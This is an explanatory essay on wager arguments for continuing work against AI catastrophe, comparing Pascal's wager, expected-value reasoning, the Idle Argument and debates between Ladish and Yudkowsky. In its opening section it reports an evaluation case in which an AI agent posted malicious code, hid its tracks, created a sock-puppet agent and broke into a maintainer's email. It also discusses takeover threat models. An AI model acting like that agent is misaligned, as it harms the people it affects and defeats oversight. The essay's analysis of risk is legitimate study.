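# Wager arguments for acting as if AI catastrophe can still be prevented

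## Why people who expect catastrophe ask whether to keep trying

A wager argument is an argument for acting as if something is true because the action makes no difference if it is false. The best-known example is Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century case for living as though God exists. Some people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence reason about their work in the same way. They think AI will probably cause a catastrophe, and a few suspect that nobody can stop it any more. They keep working because their effort might change a great deal if the catastrophe can still be prevented, and would change nothing if it can't.

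People disagree about how much follows from this. The argument might support only continuing the work, or it might also affect which plan to choose, how much to spend on it, and what to believe about the odds.

### The catastrophe in question

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment becomes catastrophic when the system is so capable that people cannot correct it or switch it off.

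Ordinary training can produce the first half of that. Companies have human raters score a model's answers and then adjust the model towards the high-scoring ones, so it learns to score well, which is not quite the same as learning to help. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent this method, described a case of where it can lead at the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reported the case in *'Sock puppets'*. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent covered its tracks, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and backed up the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

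An agent like that is a nuisance as long as people can shut it down, but Christiano fears systems that they cannot shut down. In the opening lecture, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length, he defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would have as much hope as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. Even if nobody died, humans would no longer govern themselves. "Catastrophe" therefore covers both extinction and a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

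A catastrophe can also build up gradually. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes several bad futures, including a "hot mess" in which many separate factors add up to a very bad outcome and nobody can point to a single cause. The more gradual the disaster, the harder it is to say when it became unavoidable.

### The point of no return

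In conversations about careers, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo often heard people estimate how many years remained before an AI takeover and ask whether a long career plan could produce results in that time. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), he argued that they should instead plan around the point of no return, when people who work on AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That point might come years before any AI holds power.

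He gave three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. AI takeover may take years longer, but the outcome is already fixed. In the second, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, their abilities are improving much faster than safety techniques, and so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. The newspapers at that point would mostly be reporting a boom. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

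A ship that needs three kilometres to stop is past saving when the rocks are two kilometres ahead, even if the water around it is calm. The point at which it can no longer be saved depends on the means available. With a stronger engine or a tug alongside, the same ship could still stop. Kokotajlo's definition likewise refers to what a particular group of people can do with the influence it has, so another group with more influence might still have time.

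His definition is also looser than the one the wager needs. He meant a large drop in influence, which he said might happen over several years or could have begun long ago. Effort still does a little good after such a drop. From here on, "point of no return" means the time after which no available action can prevent catastrophe, because only then does further work on prevention change nothing.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a week after the first lecture, Christiano described something close to the laboratory example as a present danger. He said that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the methods for building it would leak or be stolen. Slowing down at that stage would be costly and painful. He added that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to detect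 when things were starting to go wrong. If he is right, the point could pass without anyone in charge knowing.

### Three cases that look alike from inside

Better monitoring would help, but it could not make anyone certain that catastrophe can no longer be prevented. That would require knowing that every available action fails, including the ones nobody has thought of. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, compared the situation to a losing position in the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a good player works out which remaining draws could still win the game (the player's "outs") and plays for one of them. A commenter objected that a Magic player knows what those cards are, whereas nobody has a list of the ways to prevent catastrophe. The objection was meant as a warning against false confidence in a favourite plan, but it applies equally to confident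 despair, because a person who cannot list the ways out cannot be sure that none is left.

More evidence may not arrive in time, either. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute before moving to the organisation Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he argued that several of the most basic disputes about AI safety will probably stay open until it is too late to change course, so people have to act without settling them.

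A person who expects catastrophe faces three possibilities. In a safe case, catastrophe will not happen no matter what anyone does. In a winnable case, people can prevent catastrophe, but it will happen if they don't try. In a lost case, people can no longer prevent it.

| | If people work on prevention | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe case | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Winnable case | They may prevent catastrophe | Catastrophe |
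| Lost case | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

People do not know which of the three worlds they are in, so they can only divide their confidence among them. A single figure for the chance of catastrophe does not show this division, because it combines the lost cases with the winnable cases in which people try and fail. Two people who both put the risk at 90% may disagree about whether there is any point in working to prevent catastrophe if one thinks nearly all of the risk comes from lost cases and the other thinks most of it comes from winnable cases that humanity is currently on course to mishandle.

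### How grave informed opinion is

At the end of 2026, people with long experience in the field give high estimates of the risk. Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and has recently joined its board, told the Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Pressed on what "high" meant, he said "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, Wells reported. He told Patel that the risk for the next twelve months alone was nearer 10% than 1%. Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, but said that he was not claiming precision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk, goes further. *The Problem* (2024) says MIRI's research scientists believe that smarter-than-human AI, if it comes this decade, will result in "an unprecedented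 catastrophe".

Christiano, Irving and MIRI all place a good part of the danger in cases where catastrophe can still be prevented, so they hardly need a wager to justify their work. Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumes that developers go at full speed. He hopes the true figure is lower because he hopes governments will slow them down, though he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. Irving thinks that human actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and MIRI's forecast is conditional.

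The wager matters most to people with a bleaker outlook. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in an April 2022 essay that humanity's prospects were so poor that doubling its chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Ladish, replying to the essay, took it to mean that humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a strategy that could plausibly work.

Other well-informed people are almost certain that AI will not cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risk. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed poor oversight and leaky containment for recent incidents in which AI agents got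 out of hand, and called the incidents "totally preventable". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species.

LeCun also thinks that extinction warnings from the heads of AI companies do harm by frightening the public and damaging the industry. This matters for the wager because, if he is right, trying to prevent a catastrophe can do harm even if AI is safe.

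### The wager, and Pascal's

The simplest version of the argument is that if catastrophe was never going to happen, or if nobody can prevent it any longer, working to prevent it makes no difference to whether it happens. The work matters only if people can still prevent catastrophe, so they should act as if they can.

Pascal's version appears in his unfinished notes, the *Pensées*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* identifies several arguments there, the first of which most closely resembles the AI wager. Pascal wrote that reason cannot decide whether God exists, yet everyone has to bet one way or the other. If God exists, those who bet on God gain everything and those who bet against are left in misery. If God does not exist, both end up where they started. The encyclopedia calls this pattern superdominance, meaning that one option's worst result is at least as good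 as the other's best, and that the first option does strictly better in at least one state of the world.

The AI wager has exactly this pattern without the safe case, since the worst outcome of trying is then catastrophe, which is also the only outcome of not trying. Including the safe case weakens the pattern, because a person who does nothing in a safe world ends up better off than one who tries in a world where catastrophe is unavoidable. Within each case, trying still leads to an outcome at least as good as not trying, as long as it requires no sacrifice.

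Both weaknesses in Pascal's argument also apply to the AI wager. An atheist who gives God's existence a probability of zero has no reason to bet on it, and a person who is certain that catastrophe can't be prevented has no reason to work on prevention. Pascal also imagined an opponent who replies, "I may perhaps wager too much." Devotion takes up a life that the believer could have spent otherwise. Work on AI risk takes money and years, and LeCun thinks it also does harm. Once trying has drawbacks, the structure of the wager isn't enough to decide whether to try, and the probabilities have to be considered too.

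In the most famous version of Pascal's wager, the reward is infinite, so any positive chance of it outweighs any finite stake. The AI wager as stated above does not rely on an infinite reward, and whether it relies on tiny probabilities in some other way is a separate dispute. Pascal also wanted his reader to believe in God, or at least to take steps towards believing, whereas a person can follow the AI wager by acting as if catastrophe is preventable, even while believing that it probably is not.

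### Expected value and conditioning

People usually take the probabilities into account by comparing expected values. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's Wager Revisited*, illustrates this with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. In a version with invented numbers, the chance of rain is 20%, getting soaked is as bad as losing 10 points, and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella all day is as bad as losing 1 point. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of −1, since carrying it is a nuisance whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected value of −2, from a 20% chance of losing 10 points. Taking the umbrella is therefore the better choice, even though it probably won't rain. If the chance of rain were 5%, leaving the umbrella at home would have an expected value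 of −0.5 and would be the better choice.

Now suppose the forecast is worse, with a 70% chance of a gale that turns any umbrella inside out, a 20% chance of ordinary rain and a 10% chance of a dry day. The walker gets wet in a gale with or without the umbrella, so the gale lowers both options by the same 7 points. Taking the umbrella is still better by 1 point, even though the walker expects a gale, but only because the chance of ordinary rain is large enough to outweigh the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. In the AI wager, the dry day corresponds to the safe case, ordinary rain to the winnable case and the gale to the lost case.

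Conditioning, by contrast, means reasoning as if a proposition were true and adjusting all other probabilities to fit. A walker who conditions on ordinary rain takes an umbrella, but also assumes that the ferry will run and the cliff path will be no worse than muddy, and so plans a day on the cliffs. With a 70% chance of a gale, that plan could kill somebody, and the reasons for taking an umbrella don't support it. Similarly, a researcher can work on a safety technique because it would help in the winnable cases, and still expect to fail. But a researcher who conditions on those cases might also assume whatever else would have to be true in them, such as that governments will cooperate or that alignment will prove easier than it looks, and make plans that do harm if those assumptions are false.

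People who take the danger seriously have given three main answers about how to act. One is to act as if catastrophe can still be prevented. Another, which Yudkowsky has urged, is to plan for the world one actually expects, however grim. The third is to weigh every case by its probability and by how much a given effort would change the outcome, including cases where prevention has failed but people might still reduce the harm.

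## The case for acting on the cases that can still be won

Much of the case for acting as if catastrophe can still be prevented is arithmetic. To choose between two actions, people need to know only how the results would differ. A world in which both actions end the same way therefore gives no reason to prefer either, however likely that world is.

Expected value is a sum over the possible cases, so to compare actions A and B, subtract one sum from the other. As long as the probabilities are the same in both sums, this leaves

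EV(A) − EV(B) = Σ p(c) × [V(A, c) − V(B, c)]

Here p(c) is the probability of case c, V(A, c) is the value of the outcome if someone takes action A in that case, and Σ sums over all the cases. If A and B lead to the same outcome in some case, the bracketed term is zero and that case adds nothing to the sum. When the choice is between working on prevention and doing nothing, this is true of the safe and lost cases, so only the winnable case matters.

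### A worked example

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 15% to the safe case, 5% to the winnable case and 80% to the lost case. In the winnable case, the work other people are already doing gives humanity a 20% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a new research programme would raise that to 40%. These numbers are invented.

| Case | Probability | Survival without the programme | Survival with it | Gain |
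|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 15% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Winnable | 5% | 20% | 40% | 1 percentage point |
| Lost | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Overall | 100% | 16% | 17% | 1 percentage point |

The programme lowers the risk of catastrophe from 84% to 83%. The whole reduction comes from a case that its supporters think is 5% likely to be the real one.

Now suppose a second plan needs the same staff and would raise survival in the winnable case only to 30%. It is worth half a percentage point, so the first plan is better. Suppose good news then lowers the probability of the lost case from 80% to 30%. If those 50 points all go to the safe case, the two plans are still worth 1 point and half a point. If they all go to the winnable case, the plans are worth 11 points and 5.5. The first plan is better either way, so the staff can choose between the plans without agreeing on how likely doom is.

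The argument also works for optimists. A person who gives the safe case 80%, the winnable case 5% and the lost case 15% puts the risk of catastrophe at 19%, but also values the programme at one percentage point. To value the programme equally, the two people must agree on the probability of the winnable case. If one gives it 5% and the other 55%, they will still rank the plans the same way, but they may disagree sharply about whether the better plan deserves its budget.

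The example oversimplifies by treating the winnable case as a single situation. Suppose 3 of its 5 percentage points belong to worlds where a technical method would work if somebody found it in time, and 2 belong to worlds where only an international agreement to slow down would help. A research plan raises the chance of survival by 20 points in the technical worlds, and a diplomatic plan raises it by 25 points in the agreement worlds. Neither helps in any other world, so research adds 0.6 points overall and diplomacy adds 0.5. Then two large governments say they are willing to talk, and 10 points move from the lost case to the agreement worlds. Diplomacy now adds 3 points, while research still adds 0.6. A fall in the probability of the lost case leaves the ranking unchanged only if the winnable worlds keep the same proportions to one another, and real news will often raise the probability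 of one kind of world more than another.

People can accept that the lost case cancels out without accepting expected value as a rule for every choice. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which became the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, include the same step. His postulate P2 requires a preference between two actions to depend only on the states of the world in which their outcomes differ. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) explain that Savage motivated P2 with an informal idea of dominance, roughly that an action is better than its rival if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. They show that P2 is equivalent to a dominance condition. Anyone who wants the lost case to count in the comparison has to reject that condition.

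Many people break P2 in practice. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of gambles in which people commonly switch their preference when an outcome shared by both gambles changes, often because one of the gambles then offers certainty. Someone with that taste might value raising humanity's chances from 99% to 100% far more than raising them from 16% to 17%, though both count as a gain of one point in the calculation above.

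### When the lost case does not cancel

The subtraction used the same probabilities in both sums, so it holds only if the action doesn't affect whether the case is lost or winnable. The strict definitions guarantee this, because if no available action by anyone can prevent catastrophe, no action can turn a lost case into a winnable one. But people usually use "lost" more loosely. They mean something like lost at the current pace of AI development, or lost for a small research community on its present budget, and an action can change those conditions.

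A campaign for slower development might not improve the odds of survival within any case, but still move 4 percentage points of probability from the lost case to the winnable one. In the example, that would raise the overall chance of survival from 16% to 16.8%. A row-by-row comparison of the table would miss this gain.

The same mistake can hide a loss. Suppose the research programme raises survival in the winnable case to 40%, as before, but its results also help companies build powerful systems sooner, which shifts 3 of the winnable case's 5 percentage points of probability to the lost case. Overall survival is now 15.8%, lower than without the programme, even though the programme looks helpful in the winnable row and harmless in the other two. Safety work can have such side effects. Training on human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, also helped turn language models into popular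 products.

The outcome in the lost case must not depend on the action either. Some catastrophes are worse than others, so two actions that both fail to prevent one may still lead to different outcomes. If survival has a value of 100 and the expected catastrophe a value of 0, the programme is worth one point. But if it also makes the lost case 2 points worse, perhaps by using money that would have gone on preparing for the aftermath, the expected loss is 80% of 2, or 1.6 points, and the programme does more harm than good. The same problem can arise in the safe case. If LeCun is right that extinction warnings hurt the public and the industry, a plan that relied on them would only have to make the safe case 7 points worse to cancel its benefit. People who think the winnable case is improbable therefore have to be especially sure that their plan is harmless in the other cases, because those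 cases have nearly all the probability.

The calculation also compares the programme with doing nothing, as though the staff and money had no other use. Showing that prevention is better than doing nothing does little to justify the programme if something else would do more good.

### The Idle Argument

An argument more than two thousand years old uses what looks like the same cancellation to argue that effort is pointless. Cicero gives it in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum prints in Latin and English. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero says philosophers named this the Idle Argument because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing at all in life.

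Critics used the idle argument against the Stoics, who held that fate determines everything. In *Brennan Chapter 16*, notes for a university course on Stoicism, Bailly points out that the argument applies to just about any future event, so it seemed to follow that Stoics had no reason to do anything. The argument doesn't require a belief in fate. Cicero observed that replacing "it is your fate to recover" with "it has always been true that you will recover" leads to the same conclusion. *The Idle Argument* (2005), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes a skydiver who reasons this way about whether to open the parachute. A fatalist about AI could say that humanity will either survive or not, and that safety research is useless in both cases.

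The formula's subtraction is valid only if the action doesn't change the probabilities of the cases, and the Idle Argument violates this condition. Suppose a doctor would raise a patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 90%. The Idle Argument divides the possibilities into "will recover" and "will not recover". Within each case, the outcome is the same with or without the doctor, because the outcome defines the case. Every bracket in the sum is therefore zero, and the doctor appears worthless despite moving 40 percentage points of probability from "will not recover" to "will recover".

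*The Idle Argument* locates the error in the conditional premises, which have two meanings. "If I will survive, I will survive whether or not I open the parachute" can mean merely that whoever is going to survive is going to survive, which is true but implies nothing about what would happen with the parachute closed. It can also mean that the skydiver would survive even with the parachute closed. The conclusion depends on this second meaning, which is false for nearly all skydivers.

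The historian of philosophy Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus (apud Eus., Praep. Ev. VI 8) a Source*, distinguishes two meanings of "whether or not" in the argument. In the premise about recovery, the words mean that the patient would recover even without a doctor, so a doctor is not necessary. In the premise about failing to recover, they mean that the patient would stay ill even with a doctor, so a doctor is not sufficient. In the terms used here, the first premise describes a safe case and the second a lost one. The Idle Argument assumes that every patient is in one of those two positions. It leaves out the patients who need a doctor, those who will recover with one and die without one.

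Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, had to answer the argument without giving up fate. Cicero reports that Chrysippus divided facts into simple and complex ones. "Milo will wrestle at Olympia" is complex because wrestling requires an opponent, so it would be silly to reply that Milo will wrestle whether or not he has one. Similarly, if Laius is to have a son, he must also sleep with a woman. And if the patient is to recover by means of a doctor, calling the doctor is as much a part of fate as the recovery.

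In an example preserved by another ancient author, Diogenianus, and translated by Ferreira, someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without taking a blow. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to conclude that he can fight with his hands down, because the prediction assumes that he will guard himself well. Some hopeful forecasts about AI also assume that people will take precautions. Christiano's hope for a lower risk depends on governments slowing the companies down, so a government that heard only the lower number and relaxed would be making the same mistake as a boxer who dropped his guard.

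Chrysippus also allowed for simple facts, which are harder to deal with. His example was that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. David Sedley reads this to mean that Socrates could have escaped from prison and still died that day, perhaps by falling ill on the run, because alternative paths led to the same end. Susanne Bobzien objected, in a passage that Ferreira quotes, that this reading revives the fatalist's argument that there is no point in calling the doctor, since I may be fated to die of the disease anyway.

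Bobzien's fatalist is describing the lost case, in which a doctor would make no difference, so Chrysippus's point about doctors does not help. But the patient can't tell whether the disease is incurable, and under the wager, the chance that it isn't is reason enough to call a doctor, as long as the fee is small.

The decision to call a doctor usually doesn't affect whether a disease is curable, so we can hold the cases fixed while comparing the actions. But a disease that a doctor could cure on Monday may be incurable by Friday, so a patient who waits can let a curable disease become incurable. The point of no return makes AI risk similar. Someone who accepts the wager but plans to start next year may be too late to prevent catastrophe.

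### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish popularized the wager in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, his alternative to the "death with dignity" urged in Yudkowsky's essay. Other posts were still linking to it in August 2026. Eli Rose suggested the comparison with the card game Magic: The Gathering in a conversation about Yudkowsky's essay. In Magic, two players draw cards from shuffled decks and try to reduce each other's life points to zero. A player who has fallen behind is tempted to limit the damage. For example, a player with one creature left against an army can sacrifice it to last another turn, but if the player is far enough behind, this only delays the loss. A player looking for outs, the draws that could still win the game, might instead keep the creature alive because one of those draws would make it strong enough to matter.

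The same cancellation occurs in a card game. Some draws make the player lose whichever play they choose, so the player ignores those draws when choosing a play but still counts them when estimating the chance of winning. Ladish stressed this, writing that a Magic player at long odds isn't deluded and knows that most possible states of the game end in defeat. He thought the strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the state of mind differed.

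Magic players also concede when they can't win. In *Winning Games You've Lost*, Handy imagines a deck that contains only land and a spell that does three points of damage. The opponent has eight life points left and will win in two turns. The player needs three damage spells but has too few draws left to get them, so there are no outs. Handy advises conceding and saving the time for the next game, or for something else in life. This advice is sound because the player knows every card in the deck. Humanity doesn't have a complete list of its outs, and it may not get another chance if it fails. But Handy's point that time has other uses also applies to AI.

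Critics of such advice worry that it permits wishful thinking. Yudkowsky had warned against planning around "comfortable improbabilities", meaning unlikely assumptions that people adopt because their plans would work if the assumptions were true. Ladish agreed that his own slogan carried this risk, but he distinguished such assumptions from things that have to go right for humanity to survive. He expected any workable plan to need several things to go right. He thought a person could reasonably pick one and start working on it, even if they doubted that the rest would happen in time.

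Another example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose survival requires three independent things, with chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, so the chance of getting all three is 1%. Work that raises the last chance from 10% to 20% doubles the total to 2%, and it helps in every world where the other two go right. A different plan works only if alignment turns out to be easy. Suppose the winnable case has a probability of 5%, alignment is easy in a tenth of the winnable worlds, and the plan adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival in that tenth. The plan then raises the overall chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who assumes that alignment is easy in all the winnable worlds will estimate a full point, which is ten times too high.

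The value of improving one component depends on the chances of all the others. If the other two in the first half of that example were at 1% each rather than 50% and 20%, the same work would add only a thousandth of a percentage point. People can use Ladish's advice to find where work could matter, but they still have to estimate how much difference it would make.

Ladish thought that nobody may have an out to play to yet. He didn't recommend taking the closest thing to a plan in that case and hoping it works. A person playing to outs might instead spend most of their time looking for them, such as alignment methods that could work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would allow more time and weaken the race between developers.

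### What the commenters objected to

Several readers preferred "play to your outs" to "die with dignity" as a slogan but weren't convinced that it was good advice. In a comment on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one wrote that the slogan gave the illusion of a strategy but didn't direct attention anywhere useful. This reader pictured a hundred people with no shared leadership playing to their outs and doing "a bunch of random stuff" at cross-purposes. The reader also suspected that people liked the slogan because it was a relief to have something less depressing to hold on to.

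Ladish replied that too few people were trying to come up with good plans, and that this was a bigger problem than bad plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt the researcher's motivation. Ladish thought the effect was real but didn't know how large it was. He said he was only somewhat confident that the slogan was useful even for people like himself, and not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's in general.

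His reply is about motivation, so it doesn't answer the complaint about direction, and neither does the arithmetic. People can use the arithmetic to compare plans by their effects in the winnable case, but it doesn't supply the plans or coordinate the people who carry them out. A hundred people could each follow it correctly and still get in one another's way, because each person's calculation treats the others' actions as fixed.

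Another commenter went further and advised against playing to outs at all until one is extremely sure that one's model of the world is good enough to identify them all. The commenter said that it can be very hard to tell what one's outs are even in games only slightly more complex than Magic. If one out is that the next few turns will be less devastating than expected, then almost any bet on a particular out is worse than ordinary good play. The commenter also argued that people should drop the slogan if the real advice is to learn more about the state of the game.

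Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but answered that humanity probably loses without some map to victory. He expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people had found an out and played to it. He admitted that he didn't know of any, but he was working on things that an out might require and hoping that somebody would come up with a good one.

The commenter seems to have the stronger argument here, though the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. The sum in the formula covers every winnable world, including those nobody has described and those where the danger is milder than it looks. Work that would help in many of these worlds, such as training good researchers, can be worth more than a plan that fits one of them perfectly. Ladish's own work on things an out might require is much closer to this broad kind of work than to a bet on one specific world.

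Other comments were about harm. One reader argued that it is easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan that inspires many good plans and a few reckless ones could still do harm overall. Reckless plans can also look rational to people who never ask whether someone else has an approach they have missed. Ladish had already written that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that playing to one's outs does not justify them. He called the reader's worry legitimate, but added that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The example is not very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people even though it fell far short of the cult's ambitions.

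### Affectable worlds

Ladish's player is losing badly, but *Different senses of alignment by default* shows that a person with moderate views about the risk can arrive at similar advice. The essay is anonymous and undated, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of language models, so readers can judge it only by its reasoning. People mean very different things when they ask whether alignment will happen "by default", and the essay separates five views, which fit roughly onto the three cases used here.

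| View | What would prevent catastrophe | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment by default | Very intelligent systems have good goals by their nature | Safe |
| Semi-weak alignment by default | Companies' ordinary incentives to sell safe, useful products | Safe |
| Weak alignment by default | Those incentives, plus normal levels of concern among staff, existing norms and ordinary regulation | Mostly safe |
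| Tractable alignment | Extra research, new policy and unusual care inside the companies, all of it feasible | Winnable |
| Intractable alignment | Drastic limits on AI development, probably by international agreement | Winnable with difficulty, or lost |

The author places the psychologist Steven Pinker in the first group, LeCun probably in the second, and many researchers associated with MIRI in the last. The author gives the tractable view a probability a little below 50%, but still treats it as the one to act on because the tractable world is the most "affectable", meaning that human choices have the greatest effect there. The supporting formula multiplies the probability of a world by the value of an intervention in it and by how tractable the intervention is. The last two factors together correspond to the bracket in the formula for comparing two actions.

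The author gives several reasons to think that tractable worlds dominate the sum. Special effort is less likely to be wasted there than in worlds where alignment happens by default. The best interventions are also easier to carry out than in intractable worlds, where they require countries to agree to restrict a technology they are competing over. And what people do in tractable worlds makes a large difference to the outcome.

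This argument is looser than the cancellation, because hardly any of the terms are zero. According to the essay, extra effort still helps somewhat in the semi-weak and weak worlds, and a halt to AI development could in principle save the intractable ones. The author largely sets these worlds aside because their terms look small, but whether they are small depends on disputed numbers.

Suppose that a research programme would add 10 percentage points to the chance of survival in a tractable world and nothing in an intractable one. A campaign to halt AI development would add 4 points in an intractable world but subtract 2 in a tractable one. The loss reflects the author's worry that policies designed for the intractable world could backfire in the tractable one. For someone who gives the tractable view 45% and the intractable view 15%, the research is worth 4.5 points and the campaign −0.3.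 For someone who gives them 10% and 70%, the research is worth 1 point and the campaign 2.6.

People who share the author's odds can still disagree a good deal about how strict regulation should be. The essay suggests that if catastrophe is relatively easy to prevent, transparency rules and modest legal liability may be enough to make companies careful. If it is harder to prevent, only comprehensive regulation with heavy penalties would work. Action can make a difference in both cases, but a government has to write its law before it knows which one it faces.

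## The case for planning inside the world one expects

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that wager arguments let people ignore evidence. Someone hears a good reason why a plan will fail, answers that in that case everyone is dead anyway, and carries on with the plan. If that answer were always available, no evidence could count against any plan. Yudkowsky would rather people planned inside the world they expect, even if they expect to die in it.

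### Amber and the drones

An early version of the complaint appears in Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a company that has a hundred million dollars to build "merchant drones", which will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, wants a working prototype before anyone thinks about security. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give him a few tips. Coral replies that tips won't help, because a new kind of system that thieves will attack needs people with a rare talent for security in charge from the start. Topaz lacks this talent and doesn't know it.

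Amber doesn't refute any of this. Amber reasons that if Coral is right, they are unlikely to win, so any victory will come in worlds where Coral is wrong, and it may be best to condition on those worlds. When Coral asks whether Amber says such things often, Amber says yes, whenever victory starts to look unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but calls it "sheer madness" to do it more than once.

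Amber's reasoning resembles the wager, but the wager sets aside only lost cases. Coral says only that Topaz can't build secure drones, which doesn't mean the case is lost. Coral even mentions a rival project that has far more money than Topaz and is led by someone a leading security expert vouches for. That project would be very hard, but it is worth attempting precisely if Coral is right about Topaz. By assuming that Coral is wrong, Amber ignores the worlds in which the rival project matters most.

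People who work on AI can easily make the same mistake. A researcher may say that if a certain alignment method fails then everyone is doomed, so there is no point in considering that it might fail. But if the method fails, another method or an international agreement might still prevent catastrophe, and the researcher could have been working on one of those.

### Log odds

Amber objects that raising the chance of security from 0% to 10% would still do a lot of good. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds of success and rarely adds percentage points in that way. Suppose the odds against Topaz succeeding are 1,000,000 to 1. If Coral is very polite and Topaz accepts a few suggestions, the odds against him might improve fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. His chance of success would then rise from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, which still rounds to zero.

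The same change looks sizable on a scale of log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. In base 2, doubling the odds adds one bit, and multiplying them by five adds 2.3 bits. To reach Amber's 10%, or odds of 9 to 1 against, Coral would have to multiply the odds by about 111,000, which adds nearly 17 bits.

The link between the two scales is a curve. Write p for the chance of success and L for the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Mathematicians call it the logistic curve. Its slope, the probability gained per unit of log odds, is

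dp/dL = p(1 − p)

The slope of probability with respect to log odds is largest at even odds, where it is 0.25. It is about 0.01 at a 1% chance of success and about one millionth at a one-in-a-million chance. The same small improvement in log odds therefore raises the probability of success 250,000 times as much at even odds as at one in a million. Doubling the odds from different starting points shows this effect.

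| Chance before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 15% | 26.1% | 11.1 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 85% | 91.9% | 6.9 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Coral concludes that people should give up on projects they can't save. If a project has a 15% chance of success, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

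The conclusion depends on the assumption that a given amount of work multiplies a project's odds of success by about the same factor, whatever those odds are to begin with. This is plausible when success needs many separate things and fixing one leaves the others broken, but less plausible when one event could remove the main obstacle, as might happen if Topaz resigned and a security expert took over. An investor can also drop a doomed drone company and back another, and a Magic player can concede and start a new game, but humanity has no second Earth. Coral does agree to talk to Topaz in the end, saying that trying is easy and that a character in a dialogue gives up little by doing so.

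### Dignity as a quantity

In the essay he published on April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky placed humanity at the bottom of the same curve. Its title presented "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The title was partly a joke, but Yudkowsky's pessimism was real, and *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the essay only "ostensibly" a joke.

Yudkowsky proposed that people aim for dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, even if the chance of survival remains too small to notice. He denied that this meant accepting death without a fight, since that would not improve the odds. But he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, had burned out somewhat, and was now trying a little less hard. That fits the curve of survival probability against log odds, which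 is steepest at 50%, where the same effort adds the most to the chance of survival.

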